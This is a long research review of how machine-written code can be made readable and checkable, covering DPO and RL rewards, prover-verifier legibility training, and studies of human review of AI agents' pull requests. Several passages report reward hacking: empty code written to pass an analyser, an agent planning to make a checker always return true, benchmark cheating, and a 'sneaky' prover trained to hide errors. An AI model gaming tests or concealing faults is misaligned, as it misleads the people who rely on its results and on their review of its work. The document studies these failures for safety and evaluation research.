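Preference optimisation uses two answers to the same request, one better than the other. Both programs can pass the tests, so a pair can carry information about style that a test result can't. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, each pair contributes a loss that training tries to reduce:

margin = β × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the better program) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the worse program)]

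loss = ln(1 + e<sup>−margin</sup>)

The old probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, and β controls how far the new model can drift from it. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of `late_fine_cents` and halves that of `f`. The margin becomes ln 4, and the loss falls to ln 1.25, or about 0.22.

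*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) describes a set of such comparisons, with 10,000 coding instructions and four answers to each from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 scored the answers on five coding preferences and added written comments. After training on this data, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct matched the preferences better than larger models did. It also solved more problems than before on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests.

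The weakness, as Kadam points out, is that GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the result. The model may have learned to write code that GPT-3.5 scores highly, which may not be the code a maintainer prefers. Kadam also found no study of code that used judges' scores as a reward and controlled for the judges' bias towards longer answers.

A team's own review history could supply better pairs. When the Microsoft reviewer objected to `res` and the author changed it to `queryResults`, the two versions formed a pair that reflected that team's preferences.

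### Rewarding tests and clean reports together

Reinforcement learning can also reward style directly. REAL, the system that Yao and colleagues developed, combines tests with a static analyser:

quality = 1 if the analyser finds no fault, otherwise 0

function = number of tests passed ÷ number of tests

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a program that can't run gets −1 instead. The analyser for maintainability is MyPy, which checks types (the kinds of data a program handles). For example, it reports functions that don't declare what type of value they return, and arithmetic that mixes text with numbers.

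Yao and colleagues included the tests because, in early experiments that rewarded quality alone, the model learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. Such programs scored well because they contained no real code that could trigger a report. If each line of real code has, say, a 5% chance of triggering one, a ten-line program is clean only 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60% of the time.

The table shows three possible rewards applied to the library fine example, with its five tests and α = 1/2. Code that always returns 0 passes two of the tests, because there is no fine for books that are 0 or 3 days late.

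| Program | Quality alone | REAL's reward | Quality counts only if every test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment and no code | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| `return 0`, with types declared | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| `late_fine_cents`, without types | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `late_fine_cents`, with types | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `f`, with types | 1 | 1 | 1 |

REAL's reward deals with the empty program and gives the highest score to a correct function with types. But a function that never charges anyone still scores higher than a working one that lacks types. The last column avoids this by making secondary rewards conditional on the code working, as *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses a weaker condition. Its five-part reward includes test results and a Pylint check, and the Pylint part counts only if the program parses. An empty Python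 file also parses, so that condition alone would not exclude it.

Each of these rewards gives the last two rows the same score, even though one is the cryptic `f` with its types declared and the other is a version that a librarian could check.

REAL did well on the measures it used. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 519 test tasks.

| Training | Passed all tests | No MyPy faults | Both |
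|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| None, but a prompt asks for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| REAL | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding the quality reward didn't reduce correctness compared with training on tests alone. The model trained only on quality didn't collapse here either, since it still solved 56.5% of the tasks. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, came much closer to collapse when trained only on quality. Its code had no MyPy faults 99.8% of the time, but the share that passed all the tests fell from 20% to 4%.

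MyPy both supplied part of the reward and measured the result, so the 92.3% is weak evidence of readability in general. Much of the improvement may come from learning to declare types, since a missing type declaration counts as a fault. Declaring types is a useful convention and can prevent bugs, but the code's names and structure may not have changed.

### Fewer warnings, but much the same code

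Kadam tested fine-tuning with measures that had not been used in training. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on working solutions with no analyser reports, DPO on pairs of working programs in which the preferred one had fewer reports, and reinforcement learning that rewarded passing tests and having no reports. The trained models used the same best-of-four sampling as the untrained model.

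| Gemma 4 31B | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single attempt | 26.52 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Untrained, best-of-four | 19.23 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.73 | 8.46 | 4.54 |
| DPO | 15.08 | 8.73 | 4.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.93 | 8.39 | 4.51 |
| Untrained, analyser loop | 10.19 | 9.01 | 3.94 |

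Reinforcement learning removed a third of the issues that best-of-four sampling had left. The judge's score rose by 0.03, well within the 0.11 margin of error, and the change in complexity was also negligible. People rated code from the trained models within 0.07 points of code from best-of-n sampling, with a margin of error of about 0.26. On the smaller Gemma model, the judge scored code from reinforcement learning 0.17 points higher, but code from DPO slightly lower.

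Reinforcement learning has one clear advantage over the analyser loop. It brought the issue count nearly as low without lowering the judge's score.

The effect on correctness is unclear. On HumanEval+, the three trained versions of the 31B model scored 8 to 11 points below a single attempt by the original model. On programming contests held after the models' training, their scores were within half a point of the original's. The older HumanEval+ problems may have leaked into the original model's training data, or the original model may have been so close to a perfect score that almost any change would lower it.

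A count of model calls also leaves out training time. Each run took between several hours and a few days, though every later use of the model benefits. Ten of the 66 published techniques that Kadam compared on the larger Gemma model involve training, and nearly all of these need just one call per task afterwards. On everything they targeted, seven of the ten did better than a single attempt by the untrained model, but only three did better than the best of two attempts. Most of the differences in that second comparison were small enough to be due to chance.

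### When the reward is easier to earn than the goal

Making quality depend on tests is only as safe as the tests. This program passes all five of the library's tests, declares its types and has a sensible name:

```python
def late_fine_cents(days_late: int) -> int:
    """Return the fine, in cents, for a book returned late."""
    return {0: 0, 3: 0, 4: 25, 10: 175, 60: 1000}[days_late]
```

This code would earn the full reward in every column of the earlier table, yet it stops with an error if a book is five days late. Hidden tests would catch the problem if the model could not see or change them, but models sometimes try to. Kadam cites an agent in a training run that planned to make the checking function always return "true". Kadam also cites a benchmark designed to detect programs written around particular tests, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

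In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team measured how often its coding agents cheated during training. In about 4% of attempts, an agent looked for an existing solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so the reward favoured cheating. The team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored what the agents did as well as what they produced. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

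The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as a model improves, because training also teaches the model to exploit any gap between the reward and what people want. Conventions create one such gap because, the team notes, the real purpose of a change may depend on project conventions or maintainers' expectations that appear in neither the instructions nor the tests.

A model judge can assess how readable code is, but a model in training can learn to exploit the judge. When the Qwen Team trained agents to build web pages, judges that read the source code could be fooled by longer answers. The team switched to a judge that opens and uses the page in a browser. This judge is harder to fool, but it doesn't assess readability, because using a page doesn't show how its code is written.

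Other rewards do depend on the text of a change. *CodeMidas* mentions SWE-RL, which rewards similarity to the change that human developers made, and Agentic Rubrics, which scores a change against criteria drawn from the codebase. Rewarding similarity has the same flaw as scoring code with BLEU. Criteria from the codebase are more promising for teaching conventions, since they could include rules like counting in cents.

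OpenAI (2025) says it trained codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent, to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences", though this describes the aim of the training and not how well it worked. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also warns that a model trained too hard to satisfy an automatic reviewer may become overly cautious or adopt a mannered style that frustrates users. This is one reason it trains the automatic reviewers that people use as a separate task.

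### Training solutions to be checkable

All these rewards define good code in advance, through rules, examples or a judge's opinion. Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded a model for solutions that a weaker model could check. They based their method on an earlier idea, the prover-verifier game, and repeated this cycle for several rounds:

1. *Train the verifier.* A small model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
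2. *Train the prover.* A much larger model writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and still convince the verifier.
3. *Update the verifier's examples.* The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

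The aim is to train a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that no sneaky solution can fool. The most successful version of the reward compares each solution's verifier score with the average for the same problem. In the helpful role, the prover gets a reward of 2 for a correct solution that scores 2 points above average, and −2 for a wrong solution with that score. Any solution at or below average gets −1, even if it is correct, so the prover is penalized for correct solutions that are hard to check.

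Over the rounds of training, people checked the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they could check them as well as they had checked the model's solutions from before the training, and the model solved many more problems than before. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI reports that it improved half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as about 60% for the model trained for legibility and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

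The verifier's size mattered. The method worked when the verifier had been pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training was unstable with a ten-thousandth, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The sneaky role may matter too, because people became no better at checking solutions when Kirchner and colleagues simply rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, although that human test had design flaws.

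The method also has the awkward by-product of a model with practice at hiding errors. In another test with design flaws, the sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle in later rounds, and people found fewer of them. Such a model could, however, help to train reviewers.

Kirchner and colleagues used only school mathematics problems, but they name coding as a possible next step. In a version for code, hidden tests could show which programs were correct. The sneaky prover might use `GRACE_DAYS` in the wrong place, and the verifier would have to learn to compare names with what the code does. This training would address the danger that readers check code less carefully when it looks familiar.

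Kim and Lee also used school mathematics, but changed the method in a way that would suit code. They trained one model to get the right answer, then a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. The first model scored 57.0%, and the rewritten solutions scored 56.9%. Their version of the original game scored 22.3%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. Kim and Lee used small, old models, and they suggest that the original game may have done so badly partly because their version of it didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution. They noticed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

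For code, the first model could write a working program and the second could rewrite it in the team's style, with tests to check that its behaviour had not changed. The second model would need the original request as well as the program, because a reader can't tell from code like `f` what its numbers mean.

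## Do people review and maintain machine-written code effectively?

Readable code makes a program safer only if somebody reads it and notices what is wrong. In the records of open-source projects, people take part in reviewing only a minority of agents' pull requests, and individual reviewers approve more of them over time. In the main experiment on maintenance, developers extended AI-assisted code about as well as other code, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

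### Does anyone read the code?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61% and only AI reviewers for another 23%, so 84% showed no sign of a human reviewer.

People may have reviewed some pull requests that have no comments. A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because nothing in the data separates silent approval from no review. The person who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before the pull request existed.

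In the same dataset, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that maintainers merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex. Half of the completed requests received a decision within about a minute of being opened. Nobody can review a substantial change in that time, so either someone had read the code beforehand or the project accepted it largely unread.

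To find out whether people neglect machine-written code in particular, Duma and colleagues looked at repositories where the dataset also had pull requests by people.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Only agents reviewed | A person took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all repositories | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, repositories with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
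| By people, the same repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In repositories with both kinds of request, people took part in reviewing each kind about equally often. The 84% is therefore due in large part to the other repositories, where a person took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' requests. In many of those repositories, one developer may direct an agent and merge the result, but Duma and colleagues did not test this.

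The records can also overstate human review. Duma and colleagues counted short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as review because they could not reliably tell these from real criticism. About 26% of people's comments on agents' requests told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a linter failure, compared with 2% of their comments on people's requests.

Most of the studies of GitHub records described here use this dataset, AIDev, which covers agents' pull requests from 2025. These studies therefore describe agents older than today's, and any fault in the dataset affects them all.

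### What reviewers object to

When people comment on agents' code, their discussions run slightly longer than those about human code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each attached to a particular block of code. Conversations that a person started about an agent's code had 11.8% more rounds than those about human code, which averaged 1.76. That is about one extra round in every five conversations.

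Some of the extra comments come from the agents, so not all of them reflect closer reading. In one exchange of 16 comments, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it could not create one. The reviewer ended by asking the agent to mention this limit before making such offers.

Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. Requests for clarification, such as why a line was removed, made up 31% of people's comments on human code but 17% of their comments on agents' code. Reviewers more often just told the agent what to change. This may save time, but reviewers who don't ask the reason for a change may miss that there wasn't one.

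Around half of people's comments on either kind of code were about making it clearer or better structured rather than fixing defects. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) gives a finer breakdown for agents' code, using a language model to sort about 19,000 review comments by theme.

| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Whether the code works, changes to its logic, and new features | 38.5% |
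| Restructuring, simplifying and removing repetition | 14.0% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style, including readability and consistency | 10.3% |
| Security | 2.9% |

The second, third and fourth themes all concern readability or maintenance, and together they account for nearly as many comments as the first. But the breakdown doesn't include comparable figures for human code, so it doesn't show whether agents' code gets more complaints about style.

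Reviewers' complaints often lead to changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 214 pull requests by agents that were revised during review. Of these, 27% were refactored, meaning restructured without changing behaviour, and 23% had style changes. The paper suggests that agents often do poorly on project-specific rules. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues that is consistent with this. When people intervened in an agent's pull request, they mostly gave guidance, which included enforcing the project's conventions and explaining its context.

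These are the conventions that a general linter can't check and that teams often leave out of their instruction files. They may be more common among the complaints than the table suggests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* notes that Haider and Zimmermann had no theme for knowledge of the wider project, such as where new code belongs or which existing function it should use.

### Why maintainers merge or reject agents' changes

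Agents' pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected requests that people had commented on. In 36%, the agent had clearly failed, because checks or tests didn't pass or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as duplicating another request or going stale. The remaining 33% had no visible reason for rejection.

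None of these categories is only for code that worked but was hard to read. Some of that code may be in the requests that maintainers closed without explanation, since Peralta and colleagues say that projects sometimes enforce conventions this way. The 36% is therefore not an estimate of how many requests had problems in their code.

Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged requests. In 79%, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. In 15%, the agent revised its work after feedback or a reviewer edited it directly. These changes commonly added missing tests, corrected the settings for automatic checks or applied the repository's conventions. They seldom changed the code's purpose.

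The pattern varied greatly between agents. Reviewers had shaped 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex. The difference doesn't show that Codex wrote better code, because people use these agents in different projects and in different ways.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that reviewers are not letting through many faults in agents' code.

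This is some reassurance about the code that projects accept, but it is weak evidence of how well people review. Agents mostly received repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are harder to get wrong. People also have to find a bug before they can trace it to a change, and the data ended in November 2025, only months after many of the changes.

### What reviewers say they need

Reviewers say they are stricter with machine-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% started with less trust in the AI's requests, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them.

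| Answer | For human code | For AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the critical cases myself is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I would block approval if I was still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership would make me pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The first answer, reasoning through cases, matters most for coding conventions because it means following the code by hand. Respondents relied less on test coverage for AI code, which is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests. Readers who depend on their own reasoning benefit more from code they can follow.

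Good style alone would not satisfy them, however. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), apparently based on the same survey, Rahman and colleagues explain that a correct change can still be hard to review if it is too large, lacks a rationale or has no one who will take responsibility for it. Respondents were willing to review AI-written requests that had a limited scope, evidence beyond automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code afterwards.

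Some projects now put such demands in formal policies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found rules on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a human to be involved.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

After many reviews, people may act differently from what they report in surveys. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agents' pull requests during 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth of reviews to the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

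In the same repositories, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' requests were not getting smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people who have approved many harmless changes start approving new ones by reflex.

The fall in comments is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Objecting to a change usually takes more words than approving it, so a reviewer who read just as carefully but found fewer faults would also approve more and write less. All the main agents were updated during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. They did find similar rises across three agents among people who had reviewed more than one. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but too few people had reviewed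 enough requests from several agents to confirm it.

A project could test for habituation by adding known faults to a few pull requests each month. Reviewers would keep finding these faults at the same rate if they were approving better code, but the rate would fall if they had stopped looking.

### How a label changes the way people read

Eye trackers show more directly how people read code, because they record where someone looks and for how long. Al Madi used one to study how programmers inspect code from GitHub Copilot in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022). Comparing real machine-written code with human code doesn't show whether readers are reacting to the code itself or to their beliefs about who wrote it.

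In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI label from the effect of the code itself by using only human-written code. Each of 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. In two of the files, a comment falsely stated that an AI tool had generated certain parts and gave the supposed prompt. Other participants saw the same parts without the comment.

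People looked at the labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 for a six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage, but it made little difference for very short passages. People's eyes still typically jumped the same distance from one point to the next, whereas shorter jumps would have suggested that they were reading line by line. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly, although many said they had been more careful.

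Twelve of the 32 people also said they applied different criteria to code labeled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected few logic errors, so they focused on readability and coding conventions, while those who trusted it less focused on logic.

Fourteen participants used the prompt. Some treated it as a specification to check the code against, and others read it as an explanation. Including the prompt in a pull request is an easy way to show reviewers what the code was supposed to do, which good names and passing tests cannot fully establish.

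Other experiments give mixed results on whether such a label affects people's verdicts. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants rated the quality, readability and security of four pieces of code whose authors differed in seniority. A line with each piece stated whether its author had used AI. Seniority biased the reviews, but the statement about AI did not. Rahman and colleagues describe an older experiment in which 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when the changes carried a machine's name.

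Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files but did not count how many faults people found, so their experiment can't show whether the extra seconds helped people find them.

### Extending code that someone wrote with AI help

Maintenance tests code differently from review, because a developer has to understand a program well enough to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran the main experiment on this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Everyone worked on the same Java web application for finding recipes, and the experiment had two phases:

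1. *Write.* Developers added a way to search by time. They produced 39 working solutions with the help of AI tools, mainly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and 37 without.
2. *Extend.* Another 75 developers each received one of these solutions, chosen at random, and added a way to search by cost. None of them used AI. Forty worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on the rest.

| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Other code |
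|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The gap was 37 minutes, but times varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from a saving of 90 minutes to a loss of 38. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so Borg and colleagues often had to rely on people's own estimates of how long they had worked.

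The second phase of the experiment was also smaller than planned. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The result is good evidence against a very large difference in maintainability but weak evidence against a smaller one.

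CodeHealth, a metric from Borg's employer, CodeScene, deducts points for patterns that suggest design problems. It could hardly have revealed much here, because the experiment averaged it over the whole application. Most of that code was the same for everyone, so even a badly written search would have lowered the average only slightly.

Among developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% of the other developers. They also more often introduced long, compound conditions (18% against 3%), but the other developers more often passed many separate numbers and pieces of text between functions (26% against 8%). Orlanski and colleagues saw agents add logic to functions that were already too long, and people here did something similar when the code they inherited made that easy. Another round of changes might have shown whether this slowed anyone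 down.

Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. The first developers worked alongside their AI tools and could correct what they didn't like, so the second group inherited code that somebody already knew. Code that an agent wrote and nobody read could be harder to extend. The experiment also counted only people whose final program passed the tests, who were a third of those invited to the second phase. Anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing would be missing from the results.

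### Can familiar-looking code hide errors?

Suppose an agent misreads the library's policy and charges borrowers who overrun the grace period for every day since the due date. It might write the mistake in a conventional style:

```python
def late_fine_cents(days_late):
    """Return the fine, in cents, for a book returned late."""
    if days_late <= GRACE_DAYS:
        return 0
    return min(days_late * CENTS_PER_DAY, MAX_FINE_CENTS)
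```

It could also write exactly the same mistake in the style of an unguided search:

```python
def f(a):
    return sorted([0, 25 * a * (a > 3), 1000])[1]
```

Both functions charge 100 cents for a book four days late, when the right amount is 25. If the agent wrote the tests from the same misreading, both functions would pass them. The first version refers to the grace period, applies the maximum and looks like many other functions, so a busy reviewer might approve it at a glance. Few reviewers would approve the second version that quickly, but they might still miss the mistake.

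Some evidence supports the worry that tidy code gets less attention. Khojah and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Park and colleagues, in which people spent less time looking at code that followed a rule against deep nesting. Whether the code was correct did not affect how long the review took. In another experiment they cite, by Chandrika and colleagues, people who looked at faulty code for longer tended to find more of the bugs. Together, these results suggest that good style could reduce the attention that helps reviewers find faults. But they come from separate experiments, and people may look at clear code for less time because it takes less time to understand.

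In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers who trusted AI most expected the logic to be right and checked readability and conventions instead. As models get better at following conventions, such reviewers will find less to object to, whether or not the logic has improved. For now, odd code can still be a warning sign. One game developer said that when a person writes something strangely complex, there is probably a reason for it, but the same code from an AI immediately looks suspicious.

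The best evidence on the other side is an experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experimenters varied the code's complexity and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. Difficult code therefore doesn't reliably make readers more careful, and it can make them worse at spotting errors. Complexity isn't the same as unfamiliar style, though, because a function's length doesn't determine whether it follows conventions, and even a short one like `f` can follow none.

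Avidan and Feitelson found that misleading names pose a separate danger. A deceptive system could also write conventional-looking code, so a familiar style is not evidence that the system is honest.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the style of machine-written code and counts the defects that people find. Khojah and colleagues changed the label on the code, Singh and colleagues changed the label and the complexity, and Borg and colleagues compared code written by people who had worked in different ways. To test style, researchers could take working and faulty programs from a coding agent and prepare two versions of each that behave identically, only one of which follows coding conventions. Reviewers would get the specification and one version of each program, without knowing whether it contained a fault.

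The working programs are essential, because an unfamiliar style might make people reject everything. Suppose the results were these:

| Style | Faulty programs rejected | Working programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 60% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar | 70% | 50% |

If 10 programs in every 100 were faulty, reviewers of conventional code would catch 6 of them and wrongly reject 9 working programs, while reviewers of unfamiliar code would catch 7 and wrongly reject 45. Counting only the faults caught would make the unfamiliar style look safer, but a team that received so many false alarms would probably stop paying attention to them. The experimenters should also ask reviewers to point out and repair the fault, since someone can reject a faulty program for the wrong reason.

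Time limits would matter too. With unlimited time, a patient reader can work through `f` and may find as many faults as in the conventional version. Under a realistic limit, people might find more faults in the conventional version because they can finish reading it, or fewer because they stop too soon.

Such an experiment would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 70%, it would need roughly 350 reviews of faulty programs in each style. If each person reviewed four faulty programs, two in each style, that would require about 175 reviewers, more than five times as many as Khojah and colleagues had.

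## Are there better ways to check machine-written code than reading it?

Coding conventions exist for the people who read code. If models write most code and other models maintain it, a team could organise the code for those models instead. People would then check something other than the source, such as a formal specification, a summary or an automated reviewer's comments. They would still have to read it, and understanding it would matter just as much.

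### Code organised for agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a real product at OpenAI for which agents now do almost all of the code review. People may review pull requests but don't have to. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had the coding agent Codex write everything in it, including the tests and documentation. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 a day for each of three engineers.

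The engineers could hardly have read all the code. A million lines over 1,500 requests is about 670 lines per request, so each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day.

Lopopolo calls the repository "optimized first for Codex's legibility" and accepts that its code doesn't always match people's style preferences. The team recorded its decisions in the repository because agents can't see those made in chat threads. It preferred "boring" technologies, which are well covered in models' training data. Sometimes the team had Codex rewrite part of a public library so that agents could inspect how it worked.

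Many of the team's rules are still ordinary good practice. Its linters check naming conventions, limit file size and control which parts of the program may depend on which others. The team needed these rules because Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then turned their preferences into written rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

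This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no defect rate or comparison project. Lopopolo also says nobody yet knows how well the structure of such a codebase holds up over years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary published on Martin Fowler's software website, draws a more modest lesson from the project. It recommends directing people's attention to where it matters most, which need not mean removing them altogether.

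### Does code that suits people also suit models?

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems. Half scored at least 9 out of 10 on CodeHealth, the metric from Borg's earlier maintenance experiment. The researchers asked models to refactor the programs, then ran each program's tests to see whether the refactoring had broken anything.

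| Model | Still passed, CodeHealth 9 or above | Still passed, CodeHealth below 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| GLM-4 32B | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 94.8% |

All five mid-sized open models broke healthy code less often than messy code. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the difference could be chance, but each refactored only 1,000 programs, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Claude Code also made less risky changes, often little more than renaming variables and tidying white space. If stronger models simply handle messy code better, this reason for keeping code healthy will weaken as models improve.

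Contest solutions are unlike most code written at work, and Borg's employer sells the CodeHealth metric. CodeHealth also mainly measures structure, so these results don't show whether names affect models' performance. Other evidence suggests that they do. LILO's language model solved fewer text-editing tasks when functions had numbers for names. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which altered names and useless branches made models perform worse.

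### What layout costs a model

A model reads a program as a sequence of tokens, and spaces, line breaks and indentation take up some of them. Pan and colleagues removed this formatting wherever the language allowed it, then asked ten models to fill a gap in the middle of each program. In Java, the library function would shrink to a single line:

```java
static int lateFineCents(int daysLate){int chargeableDays=Math.max(daysLate-GRACE_DAYS,0);return Math.min(chargeableDays*CENTS_PER_DAY,MAX_FINE_CENTS);}
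```

Removing the formatting cut input tokens by an average of 24.5%. The reduction was 34.9% in Java, 31.1% in C++ and 25.3% in C#, but only 6.5% in Python, whose grammar relies on line breaks and indentation. Formatting made up a smaller share of the tokens in a separate sample of 100,000 ordinary source files per language: 14.7% in Java, 13.2% in C++ and C#, and 4.0% in Python.

The models did about as well when the code had no formatting. The largest fall in score was 4.2 percentage points, and none of the falls was statistically significant. GPT-4o's score in Python rose from 66.4% to 71.5%. Removing only one kind of formatting was riskier. Gemini 1.5 solved 67.9% of the Java tasks with no formatting at all, but 62.8% when only the line breaks were missing. Pan and colleagues suspect this is because partly formatted code is rare in training data.

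The models still wrote formatted code, so their output shrank by only 2.5%. That limits the saving, because output tokens cost more than input tokens (four times as much for GPT-4o). A detailed instruction to leave out formatting cut GPT-4o's output by 26–36% in Java, C++ and C# without reducing its accuracy. But when Gemini 1.5 was given the same instruction, it removed spaces that the language needs, writing `staticbool` for `static bool`, and its C++ score fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

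These were short tasks for models from 2024 and early 2025. Agents that edit a repository for hours have other needs. For example, they often compare versions of a file, usually with tools that work line by line. If the whole file is on one line, these tools show any edit as a change to the entire file.

### Storing one form and showing another

A team can use one code layout for models and another for people. Pan and colleagues built a tool that strips the formatting from code before a model reads it, then restores the formatting in the model's answer before a person reads it. In their tests, the conversion never altered a program's structure and took an average of 76 milliseconds.

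The tool could turn the one-line `lateFineCents` back into something easy to read, but it couldn't recover names, comments or explanatory steps. If a model shortened `GRACE_DAYS` to `g` to save tokens, software could restore the name only from a stored list, and that list would help only if the model had chosen a good name in the first place.

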